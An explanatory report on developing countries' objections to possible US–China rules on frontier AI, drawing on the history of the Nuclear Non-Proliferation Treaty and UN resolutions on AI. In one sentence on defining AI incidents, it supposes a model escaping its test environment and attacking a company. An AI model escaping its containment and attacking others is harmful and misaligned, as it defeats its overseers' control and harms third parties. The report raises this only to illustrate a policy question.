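# Global South objections to AI rules written by the United States and China

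## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not drafted joint limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, for other states to accept. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did discuss AI at a series of meetings in 2026, and since September commentators in India, Indonesia and elsewhere have been arguing against what those meetings might lead to. Most frontier systems come from American and Chinese companies, so if the two governments drafted limits between themselves and then asked every other state to accept them, many developing countries could object that the two countries were using law to preserve their own lead.

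In diplomacy, a condominium is joint control by two powers over a matter that also concerns states with no say in it. During the Cold War, French and Chinese critics used the word for US–Soviet bargains on nuclear weapons and Europe, which they believed came at other states' expense.

Objections to AI rules written by the United States and China come mainly from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, though rich countries such as Japan and Britain would also be left out of the drafting. Global South countries, whose interests only partly overlap, negotiate at the United Nations largely through the Group of 77 (G77). The G77 issues its statements jointly with China, so China would be writing the rules while aligned with the countries most likely to object to them. If the two countries did agree on a treaty, other states would join it by accession,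 the legal act by which a state enters a treaty that others have already negotiated.

### Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On 21 May Trump told reporters that they had discussed AI safeguards and that Xi saw the contest as one between "the two of us" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). Trump added that other countries were "way behind". The remark about Xi comes only from Trump, so it is weak evidence of what Xi thinks, but it is a fair guide to how Trump sees the field. On the eve of the next summit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in May.

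More preparation went into that summit, held in Washington on 23–25 September. Days earlier, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, had talked for about eight hours in New York, where the US side proposed a channel for notifying AI incidents with national-security consequences. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these quiet talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails and with Beijing's efforts to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. The summit produced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and a promise to meet again by November.

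The two governments also used different terms for the subject. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's own list of outcomes kept "artificial intelligence". The difference bears on what any later agreement would cover. Two newspaper columns interpreted the new term differently, and both could be right. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) took it as a sign that both governments now treat frontier AI as a question of strategic stability, closer to nuclear command than to trade in software. A column in The Jakarta Post was more critical, arguing that superintelligence properly means a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual and economic tasks, and that using the word loosely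 lets the two governments discuss extreme hazards without committing themselves to technical definitions.

In the weeks before the third meeting, the American side sounded warmer. Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but insisted that he would not accept rules that put the United States behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange goes further than a hotline, because governments that compare how they test models have started to work out what a dangerous model is, even if they don't intend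 to.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and came amid friction over new American curbs on AI chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his speech to APEC leaders the same day. He acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's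 *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

A day later, back at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

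The two statements appear to conflict, but they are compatible if Trump objects to rule-making by many states and doesn't count an understanding between two leaders as that. This is an inference from a few off-the-cuff sentences, which may not reflect a consistent position. Of the possible readings, it should worry developing countries most, because it means Trump would reject a process that gives them a vote and accept one that doesn't.

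The most specific claim about Shenzhen came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes both versions. The second is much narrower, since a small strike on a target that software picked and approved would violate only the first. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Joe Biden and Xi used in Lima in November 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out on 28 November.

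The United States and China have so far agreed only on crisis communication: an emergency line, a series of talks, and a spoken understanding about military decisions, known publicly mainly through Bessent. There is no draft treaty. The Jakarta Post's columnist likewise wrote after the September summit that it had set no common standards, reporting thresholds or binding restraints. Shenzhen added the word "guardrails" to the record, but no specific measures yet.

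Trump expects to meet Xi alone again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, near Miami on 14–15 December. In July, anonymous sources complained that Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda and was treating the summit as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Trump said on 4 December that he also expects 14 or 15 leaders from countries outside the G20 to attend, "more or less in a nonspeaking form" (Hindustan Times, *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*).

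### What the critics object to

The commentary since September consists of a handful of English-language columns, which show how the objection is argued but cannot show how many people hold it. The writers also tend to conflate three claims that are better treated separately, because a concession that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

Countries excluded from the drafting could object to that exclusion even if the resulting rules were fair. The Tribune's columnist wrote that the two powers had "built a private room for themselves", leaving the other 191 members of the United Nations outside. The Jakarta Post's writer objected that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no seat in the bilateral talks, and that its countries differ widely in their ability to evaluate advanced models themselves. Aditya Vashistha, who leads an initiative on global AI at Cornell University,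 made the objection more broadly. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) opens by saying that the rest of the world has little say in how others build, test and govern the technology.

Other countries were excluded in 2026, since the meetings were bilateral, but it is less clear whether this is yet a grievance. Two states do not normally have to include the rest of the world in their emergency communications, and the Tribune's columnist conceded that the channel may reduce the risk of miscalculation. The exclusion starts to matter when the two governments move from warning each other to deciding what counts as dangerous. It is also harder to excuse because there was an alternative. Days before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the European Union called for common standards on frontier models.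 Their statement, which neither the United States nor China signed, also asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance.

Another complaint is that the rules would impose unequal duties, which could be true even if every state had helped negotiate them. *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, by a former Indian ambassador to China in The Indian Express, makes this complaint most clearly. He fears a "G2 overlay", in which the two countries that hold most of the world's frontier computing power would shape the rules on frontier risk. He cites the nuclear order, in which risk reduction between the leading powers became a basis for discriminatory controls on others. (American and Soviet negotiators drafted the text of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together.) India has similarly argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities,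 as the Tribune's columnist recalled. Nothing that Trump and Xi have agreed so far puts any duty on a third state, so the complaint is a forecast that rests entirely on the nuclear analogy.

Countries that may never want to train a frontier model, and only want to use one, worry about losing access. The former ambassador pointed to June 2026, when foreign users briefly lost access to the top American models. According to the Jakarta Post, Southeast Asian countries are about to run American and Chinese frontier systems in their finance, logistics and public administration. A similar interruption later would therefore disrupt banks and ministries. Trump gave these countries another reason to worry on 20 November, when he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

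This claim has the strongest evidence of the three but the weakest connection to a joint treaty. The June cut-off needed no agreement with Beijing, and a US–China treaty might make such episodes more common or restrain them, depending on its terms. But a treaty could do damage that neither government can easily do alone if it restricted the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers publish many of these models, and the former ambassador notes that Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil are building on Chinese models or with Chinese partners. For now, a country that loses American access has an alternative, which it might lose under such a treaty.

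The best reply to these objections is that the United States and China do not get on well enough to govern AI jointly. The former ambassador himself expects competition to persist and thinks that neither government wants to slow frontier development. Commentators in Beijing see the American safety debate as an attempt to contain China. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script" for restricting China, widening the gap, and then negotiating a mutual slowdown from a position of strength. This is nearly the same as the lock-in objection, with China in place of the developing countries. If the Chinese government believes this, it would have trouble signing a text that fixed the present ranking, in which China is second.

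The reply is partly right, and the Tribune's columnist accepts that competition for markets may limit collusion and give countries like India leverage. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because rivals who disagree about which of them should lead can still agree that nobody else should catch up, as Washington and Moscow did in the 1960s in far worse conditions. The rivalry does make it likely that any joint text would be narrow and come late.

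### How a text between two could bind the rest

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. An agreement signed by Trump and Xi would therefore not bind Indonesia, for example, without its consent. The most likely way for a bilateral text to reach other states would begin with a definition and end with an invitation to those states.

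The definitions come first because the incident channel cannot work without them. The Tribune's columnist compared it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That line worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has settled what an AI incident is. To make the channel useful, officials will have to decide, for example, whether one side must call if a model escapes its test environment and attacks a company in a third country, or if it only tries to. Once they compare testing methods, as Bessent proposed, they will also have to decide at what level of capability a model needs special treatment. Although each answer looks technical, together they would settle most of a treaty's scope.

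A joint draft would then turn those working definitions into obligations. By that stage the two governments would have built procedures around their own terms and would have little reason to change them for states that join later. Other states would be invited to accede last. They would be formally free to decline, or could try to attach a reservation if the treaty permits one. In practice, their choice would depend on what they stood to lose by refusing. If the two powers made access to advanced chips or models conditional on joining, a country that depends on both powers would find it hard to stay out.

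This sequence is a reconstruction that neither government has announced as a plan, and on the public record the first step has barely begun. According to the Tribune's columnist, the two countries have yet to settle whether export controls are legitimate, how open models should be, who governs data and how far the state should regulate. Those questions make up much of what a draft would have to address. The practical advice in both Indian columns nonetheless deals mainly with the start of the sequence. The Tribune's columnist wants India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions and present them to the world as fact. The former ambassador would welcome any US–China step that lowers risk, while seeking a place in the notification arrangements and insisting on multilateral norms.

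Another reason to examine the definitions early is that they could spread without a treaty. If American and Chinese developers tested their models against thresholds agreed by their two governments, a bank in Jakarta that bought one of those models would also be adopting the thresholds. Indonesia would not have agreed to them, and it would have no treaty to reject.

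## Why the nuclear treaty was called apartheid

In 1968 a definition that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on settled the duties of nearly every other state. Article IX of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other country can qualify, and every other member has to join as a state without nuclear weapons and remain one. Critics call this nuclear apartheid because a few states hold a permanent right that the treaty denies to the rest. How far the treaty supports the former Indian ambassador's fear of a "G2 overlay" on AI depends on how it was written and what happened to the countries that refused it.

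### Two co-chairmen and their draft

Other states had given the negotiators five principles early on, in *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. The treaty should have no loopholes, contain workable means of making it effective, leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons altogether, and be a step towards disarmament. It should also embody an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the countries with nuclear weapons and those without, and the later dispute was mainly about this principle. The resolution did not say who would write the text, but few delegates doubted that the nuclear powers would. One accepted during the debate that a treaty would have to rest "from the outset on agreement between the nuclear Powers", according to the record of the UN General Assembly's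 *1372nd Meeting* (1965).

The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. According to a US State Department history, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up the committee by bilateral agreement in 1961. Their delegates chaired it jointly. France left its seat empty, and the government in Beijing had no seat on the committee or, at that time, in the United Nations.

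On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted separate drafts with identical wording. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, they had left Article III, on inspection, blank because they could not agree on it. The same day, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) declared in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* that "the issue now is not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not", but the treaty's critics held that this was the issue.

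Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, each an ally of one of the drafters, backed the text without reservation. Most of the other members wanted amendments. The co-chairmen presented a revised draft on 18 January 1968. Five days later, the British delegate, Fred Mulley, compared it with the earlier version article by article in the speech that opens the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968).

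| Request | Who asked | What the final treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to share peaceful nuclear technology, in the articles and not only in the preamble | Mexico | Article IV |
| A halt to the making of nuclear weapons, or specific steps towards one | India, Romania, Brazil | A promise to negotiate, without a date (Article VI) |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civil plants too, by stages | Sweden | Nothing, though Britain offered to accept inspection voluntarily |
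| Security guarantees for states that give up the weapons | Egypt, Romania, Nigeria, India | Nothing |
| A right to build nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Brazil, India | No such right, but a share in the benefits of other states' explosions (Article V) |
| A limited term | Italy | 25 years, then a decision on extension (Article X) |

The successful requests added promises and dates to less central parts of the treaty. The wording of Articles I and II, which separate the states that may have nuclear weapons from those that may not, did not change, and Mulley said he was glad of that.

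The three nuclear powers in the talks addressed security guarantees outside the treaty. On 12 June 1968 they submitted the United Nations' *Joint draft resolution* (1968) to the Security Council. Under it, the Council would come to the aid of a non-nuclear member that suffered a nuclear attack, but each of the three could veto such help. The non-nuclear states were still pressing for more when they held their own conference in Geneva that September. The UNODA archive, run by the UN's disarmament office, holds the conference papers.

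The Geneva committee never adopted the treaty, because adoption required unanimity. The co-chairmen had foreseen the difficulty. Over lunch on 26 August 1967, two days after the drafts were submitted, the Soviet co-chairman told his American counterpart that he saw no problem in finding a procedural way to report the text to the General Assembly, according to a note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The following March, the two co-chairmen sent the text to New York on their own authority and signature, as a delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament observed. The two governments settled the last changes between themselves on 31 May, while the Assembly was already debating the report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1968).

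The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria, 12 other African states, Burma, Saudi Arabia, France, Portugal and Spain abstained. Developing countries therefore cast 21 of the 25 votes that withheld support. But many more of them voted yes, including Mexico, Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt, so the South was not united against the two superpowers' treaty. South Africa, then under apartheid, voted for it, while two of apartheid's firmest opponents, Tanzania and Zambia, voted against.

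### What each class promised

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make, receive or seek them. Article III requires only this second group to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are meant to prevent the diversion of material from reactors to bombs. Mulley conceded that this rule discriminated, but he thought it absurd to check for diversion in countries that were free to make bombs anyway. He also responded to the worry that inspectors might learn industrial secrets or slow civil research, which would help competitors who were not inspected.

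In return, the non-nuclear states got what Leonard Weiss (2010) calls two grand bargains in *India and the NPT*. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, though suppliers kept this promise unevenly. In Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

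These promises differ greatly in strength. A non-nuclear member that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, whereas a nuclear power that has negotiated for fifty years without result can claim to have kept Article VI. The International Court of Justice weakened that claim in 1996, when it advised unanimously that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them, but it set no deadline.

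Changing which countries belong to which class is nearly impossible. An amendment needs a majority of members, as well as the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's board. The only real opportunity for change was the 25-year term. Britain would have preferred a permanent treaty, but Mulley accepted the limit because many countries wanted to be able to end the treaty if it failed to achieve its wider purposes, including disarmament.

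The members gave up this leverage in May 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely. The nuclear powers, led by the United States, promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals and a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. China tested a weapon four days later. After the extension, the non-nuclear states could complain at review conferences every five years, but they no longer had an expiry date to bargain with.

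### Jaswant Singh's argument

In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in the American journal Foreign Affairs. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, starts from the premise that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. India could therefore accept universal disarmament, or equal security for everyone, but not a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". (The vocabulary was old. Weiss quotes Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme, warning in 1956 that the new IAEA would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots.)

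Singh then argues from the nuclear powers' own conduct. Western governments keep their nuclear weapons, so they evidently believe that deterrence works in the West. Singh asks why it would fail in India, and why India's weapons would be dangerous if the nuclear powers' weapons make them safer. His argument requires him to show only that the five powers act as if nuclear weapons were good, not that they are.

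Singh then points out that many states without nuclear weapons are protected by another country's. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia could all count on the United States. By his reckoning, only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection, and he calls these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". The excluded countries, in his usage, are therefore those with neither a bomb nor a protector, a much smaller group than the non-nuclear states as a whole. His division of the world makes his case look slightly stronger than it is. He counts all of Latin America as sheltered by the American deterrent, although its governments had agreed in 1967 to make their region a nuclear-free zone, and he leaves out most of Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

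Singh ends by explaining why India tested when it did, 24 years after its first explosion. While the NPT had a fixed term, he writes, India could live with a nuclear option that it did not openly use. The treaty's extension in 1995 legitimised the five powers' arsenals permanently. The draft test ban of 1996 would then have closed India's option, after the five powers had carried out over 2,000 tests. Meanwhile China, a privileged member of the treaty, was helping Pakistan to build a bomb without being punished.

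Equality could come, though, either from the five nuclear-weapon states giving up their weapons or from India acquiring its own. Singh says he still wants the five to disarm. But the last part of his article, under the heading "Join the Club", declares India a nuclear-weapon state and offers the restraint expected of one, including a voluntary halt to further tests. None of this helped Tanzania. A government that objects to unequal rules may want to abolish the privileged status or to gain it, and it can be hard to tell which until that status is offered.

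### Replies to the charge

Some of the sharpest replies came from Indians. In *India has shot itself in the head*, published less than a week after the first explosions, the journalist Praful Bidwai (1998) doubted that the government believed its own case. Vajpayee's letter explaining the tests to President Bill Clinton mentioned China, Pakistan and the collaboration between them, but not an unequal nuclear order. *Doomsday clock*, an essay in the South Asian magazine Himal, made the same point and added that India had been safer before the tests than ten years earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved.

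Weiss traces India's dual strategy back to the beginning. Bhabha told a colleague that India "should first prove ourselves and then talk of Gandhi" and a world without nuclear weapons. In the 1956 negotiations on the IAEA, India helped defeat an American proposal to limit how much plutonium each country could keep. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, both of which it had bought under a promise of peaceful use. The government called the device a peaceful explosive, but its designer admitted in 1997 that it was "not all that peaceful". Weiss still finds India's criticism of the nuclear powers trenchant, but he objects that India demanded a timetable from them and never set one for itself.

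*The search for a scientific temper* (2010) explains the same record more kindly. It argues that after independence India wanted Western technology and also wanted to use it more ethically than the West did, so the bomb and the disarmament proposals came from the same ambition.

All of this concerns India's sincerity, but the treaty would still divide states into two classes even if India were completely insincere. The political scientist Shampa Biswas examined the word "apartheid" in a 2001 article subtitled "Race as a Postcolonial Resource?". She accepts that the charge points to a real exclusion in world politics, but she objects to how a Hindu nationalist government used it at home, presenting Indians as one wronged community while drawing new lines of exclusion among them.

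The word also fits the treaty badly because the treaty did not divide states by race. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden were in the lower class, and China was in the upper one. Weiss notes that keeping the bomb from West Germany was one of the drafters' main aims. A state also chooses to join the NPT and can leave on three months' notice, which nobody could do under apartheid. The comparison is more accurate about permanence, since a member's rank depends on what it had done by a certain date and nothing it does afterwards can raise it.

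The strongest reply is that the states without nuclear weapons got something they needed. According to the United Nations record, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General concluded unanimously in October 1967 that more nuclear powers would make nobody more secure, although they said the same of the existing arsenals. They also estimated that over ten years a modest nuclear force would cost $1.7 billion and a small, high-quality one $5.6 billion, in the prices of the time. A country like Zambia, which was never going to spend that, lost little by accepting second-class status and gained a good deal from its neighbours' binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India's experience supports the experts' conclusion. Pakistan answered India's tests of May 1998 with its own about two weeks later, and India has lived beside an openly nuclear rival ever since.

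### What refusal brought India and others

Staying out of the treaty restricted India's access to nuclear trade. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. A 1978 US law ended nuclear trade with non-nuclear states that would not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the suppliers' group adopted the same condition in the early 1990s. According to Weiss, the decades of cut-offs significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme and hurt other parts of its high-technology industry.

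India's refusal also got in the way of the test ban, which it had championed since 1954. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) traces how India went from supporting the ban to opposing it. When talks opened in 1994, India wanted the treaty and suggested that "key" countries had to be in it. After the NPT was extended the following year, India hardened its position. It asked the five recognized nuclear powers to commit to a date for disarmament, and wanted the ban to cover laboratory tests, which advanced powers could use to keep improving their weapons. Many non-aligned states backed these demands but signed the treaty even though they weren't met. On 20 June 1996, India announced that it would not sign.

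Eight days later the negotiators introduced a clause under which the ban takes effect only when 44 countries with nuclear reactors, including India, have ratified it. Singh called this coercion and a breach of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The legal claim is weak, because the clause put no duty on India and only made the other countries wait for India to ratify. India had better political grounds for objecting. Mistry reports that New Delhi feared sanctions if it held out, and resented that China had won a concession on inspections while India's formula for bringing the treaty into force was not adopted. Denouncing the treaty had also been popular in India's recent election, and the new minority government had little to gain by softening its position.

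India then blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia and Belgium took it to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India said it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

Thirty years on, the clause still keeps the ban out of force. India is one of several obstacles. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The NPT was drafted more carefully. It needed ratification by Washington, Moscow and London and by 40 other states, a number Mulley considered low enough for an early start. India's refusal in 1968 therefore did not delay that treaty. The 1996 clause was supposed to bring India into the test ban, but it gave India and 43 other states a veto.

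Holding out eventually worked for India. American sanctions over the 1998 tests eased almost at once and ended soon after September 2001. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on inspection, at the urging of the United States. India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, and got to decide which future facilities to open to inspectors. It could keep all its own uranium for weapons. A Times of India editorial that Weiss quotes said that someone had at last decided to "let India have its cake and eat it too". The suppliers insisted that the exemption set no precedent. The Hindu reported the deal in July 2008 under the headline "Accord will help end nuclear apartheid". Three years earlier, Bidwai had titled a column on the same project "Sanctifying atomic apartheid". (Both titles appear in the notes to *The search for a scientific temper*.) The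 deal ended the discrimination against India but left the division in place for everyone else. India, a very large country with an attractive market and a long border with China, could withstand 34 years of restrictions and then get an exception, but few other countries could count on that.

In July 2017, 122 states that wanted abolition adopted a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member on the same terms. It has been in force since 2021 and has more than 70 members, most of them developing countries. The nuclear powers and nearly all their allies boycotted the negotiations, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

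### Near-universal membership and a poor disarmament record

About 190 states belong to the NPT. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The 1968 vote was a poor guide to which states would join. Of the 25 governments that voted no or abstained, all except India's eventually joined, while Pakistan and Israel voted yes but stayed out. France and China, which the treaty favoured, did not join until 1992.

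Judging by these numbers, the apartheid charge did not persuade most governments to act on it, but membership doesn't show that a government thinks the treaty fair. Some joined for security, others because exporters made nuclear trade depend on inspection, and many no doubt for both reasons. The bomb has spread more slowly than people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Nine have them now, although alliances and cost deserve some of the credit along with the treaty.

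The nuclear powers' record on their side of the bargain looks worse. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made bilateral deals. New START, which capped their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal. In 2000 the NPT's members endorsed 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but the next American administration repudiated them. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The 2026 conference did not address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). "Out of the Ashes", a feature in the October 2026 issue of the association's journal, discusses how to re-energise the treaty.

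### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI rules written by the United States and China would most resemble the NPT in how they were negotiated. The United States and the Soviet Union, rivals that distrusted each other, wrote the core of the NPT in a forum they had created, let other states improve the promises around it, and went ahead when the negotiating committee could not agree. The United States and China could do the same with AI. This would be a new role for China, which had no part in the negotiations in 1968 and became a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because its October 1964 test happened to fall before the cut-off date.

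An AI treaty could also create a fixed class of holders by allowing anyone who had trained a model above some threshold by a certain date to keep it and forbidding such models to everyone else. Nobody has proposed this, but it would be grandfathering, as in Article IX of the NPT. A future cutoff date would set off a race to qualify. The NPT's drafters avoided that by choosing a past date, but doing the same for AI would confirm the present ranking.

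However, an AI treaty need not divide countries into two classes. The five nuclear powers could not have signed Article II without disarming, but the United States and China could accept the same cap on future training as every other country. Any inequality would then come from the cap's effect, since stopping everyone where they stand leaves the leaders ahead. The test ban is a closer precedent. It forbids the same act to every country, and India objected that the five had finished most of their testing before they discovered its dangers. In April 2026, a columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, also called test bans the best model for guardrails on AI, but because rivals facing mutual destruction had managed to agree on them. He counts India among the states that rejected the partial ban of 1963 as unequal, but India signed it. He wants India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the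 European Union among the negotiators, preferably under the United Nations.

The comparison with AI is weakest on economic value. Japan and Germany grew rich without nuclear weapons, because a bomb produces nothing that anyone can sell. Most countries that gave up the bomb therefore lost only some prestige and perhaps some safety. Giving up frontier AI could reduce their income in nearly every industry, so the argument that non-nuclear states gained security while giving up little does not apply. Article IV of the treaty was at least an attempt to divide the technology, so that every country could have reactors but only five could have bombs. Weiss points out that the division was imperfect, since plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, and Iran has defended its programme as enrichment for reactors. Peaceful and harmful uses of general-purpose AI are even harder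 to separate, since a model that repairs a bank's software can often find ways to break into it.

Singh's point about protectors applies to AI better than his point about weapons does. A country without a frontier model can use someone else's, much as Japan relies on American deterrence, and the arrangement is tolerable as long as the owner maintains it. But the owner can end it, as happened to the foreign users who lost access to American models in June 2026.

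AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments owned the weapons that the NPT covers and could bind themselves by signing, but companies own most frontier models. This is why the Mint columnist criticizes five executives, all heads of American or British AI developers, rather than Washington. A US–China treaty would have to bind such executives through domestic law. It could also benefit them if it kept out new competitors, and the have-nots would then include most American and Chinese firms as well as most countries.

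A closed class of holders is harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Plutonium is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh, so an inspector can tell whether some is missing. Once a model's developer has published it, or a thief has taken it, no inspector can get it back, and a ministry in Nairobi can run it without importing as much equipment as a reactor would need. This gives the drafters a reason to restrict what they can still control, such as the release of open-weight models and the sale of advanced chips, both of which poorer countries depend on.

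A nuclear bomb built in 1967 would still deter an enemy today, but this year's leading AI system will probably look ordinary within two years. A right to keep the models that existed on a given date would therefore soon be worth little. Permission to keep training better models would be more valuable, and a treaty that gave it to only two countries would be harsher than the NPT, whose five privileged members never gained an economic lead from that treaty.

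## What developing countries have asked for at the United Nations

At the United Nations, developing countries have asked mainly for a share in AI and hardly ever for limits on it. The record consists mostly of three General Assembly resolutions, a series of statements by the G77, and documents from the African Union and the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body that answers to developing countries. All of it predates the Washington summit of September 2026, and none of it discusses a treaty between the United States and China. It still matters because a joint draft would have to overcome positions these governments have already taken on AI rules in general.

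### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. The American text was resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Fifty-five countries sponsored its first draft, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia but not China. By the time the Assembly adopted it on 21 March, more than 120 states had joined the United States in backing it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

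The UN General Assembly then adopted China's text on 1 July as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, institutions and infrastructure they need to build, use and regulate AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to Capital Ethiopia's *UN General Assembly unanimously adopts resolution to bridge global AI divide* (2024).

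| | Resolution 78/265 (March) | Resolution 78/311 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | United States | China |
| Main subject | Trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Money | A call to mobilise financing urgently, without a sum | Encouragement to increase financing, without a sum |
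| Safety | A list of 17 measures, among them testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents | General principles |
| Follow-up | None of its own | A report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties |

Neither resolution went to a vote. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) called the July adoption unanimous, but that means only that no member asked for a vote. A government that disliked a paragraph could let it pass, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that states can legally ignore. In both texts the Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act.

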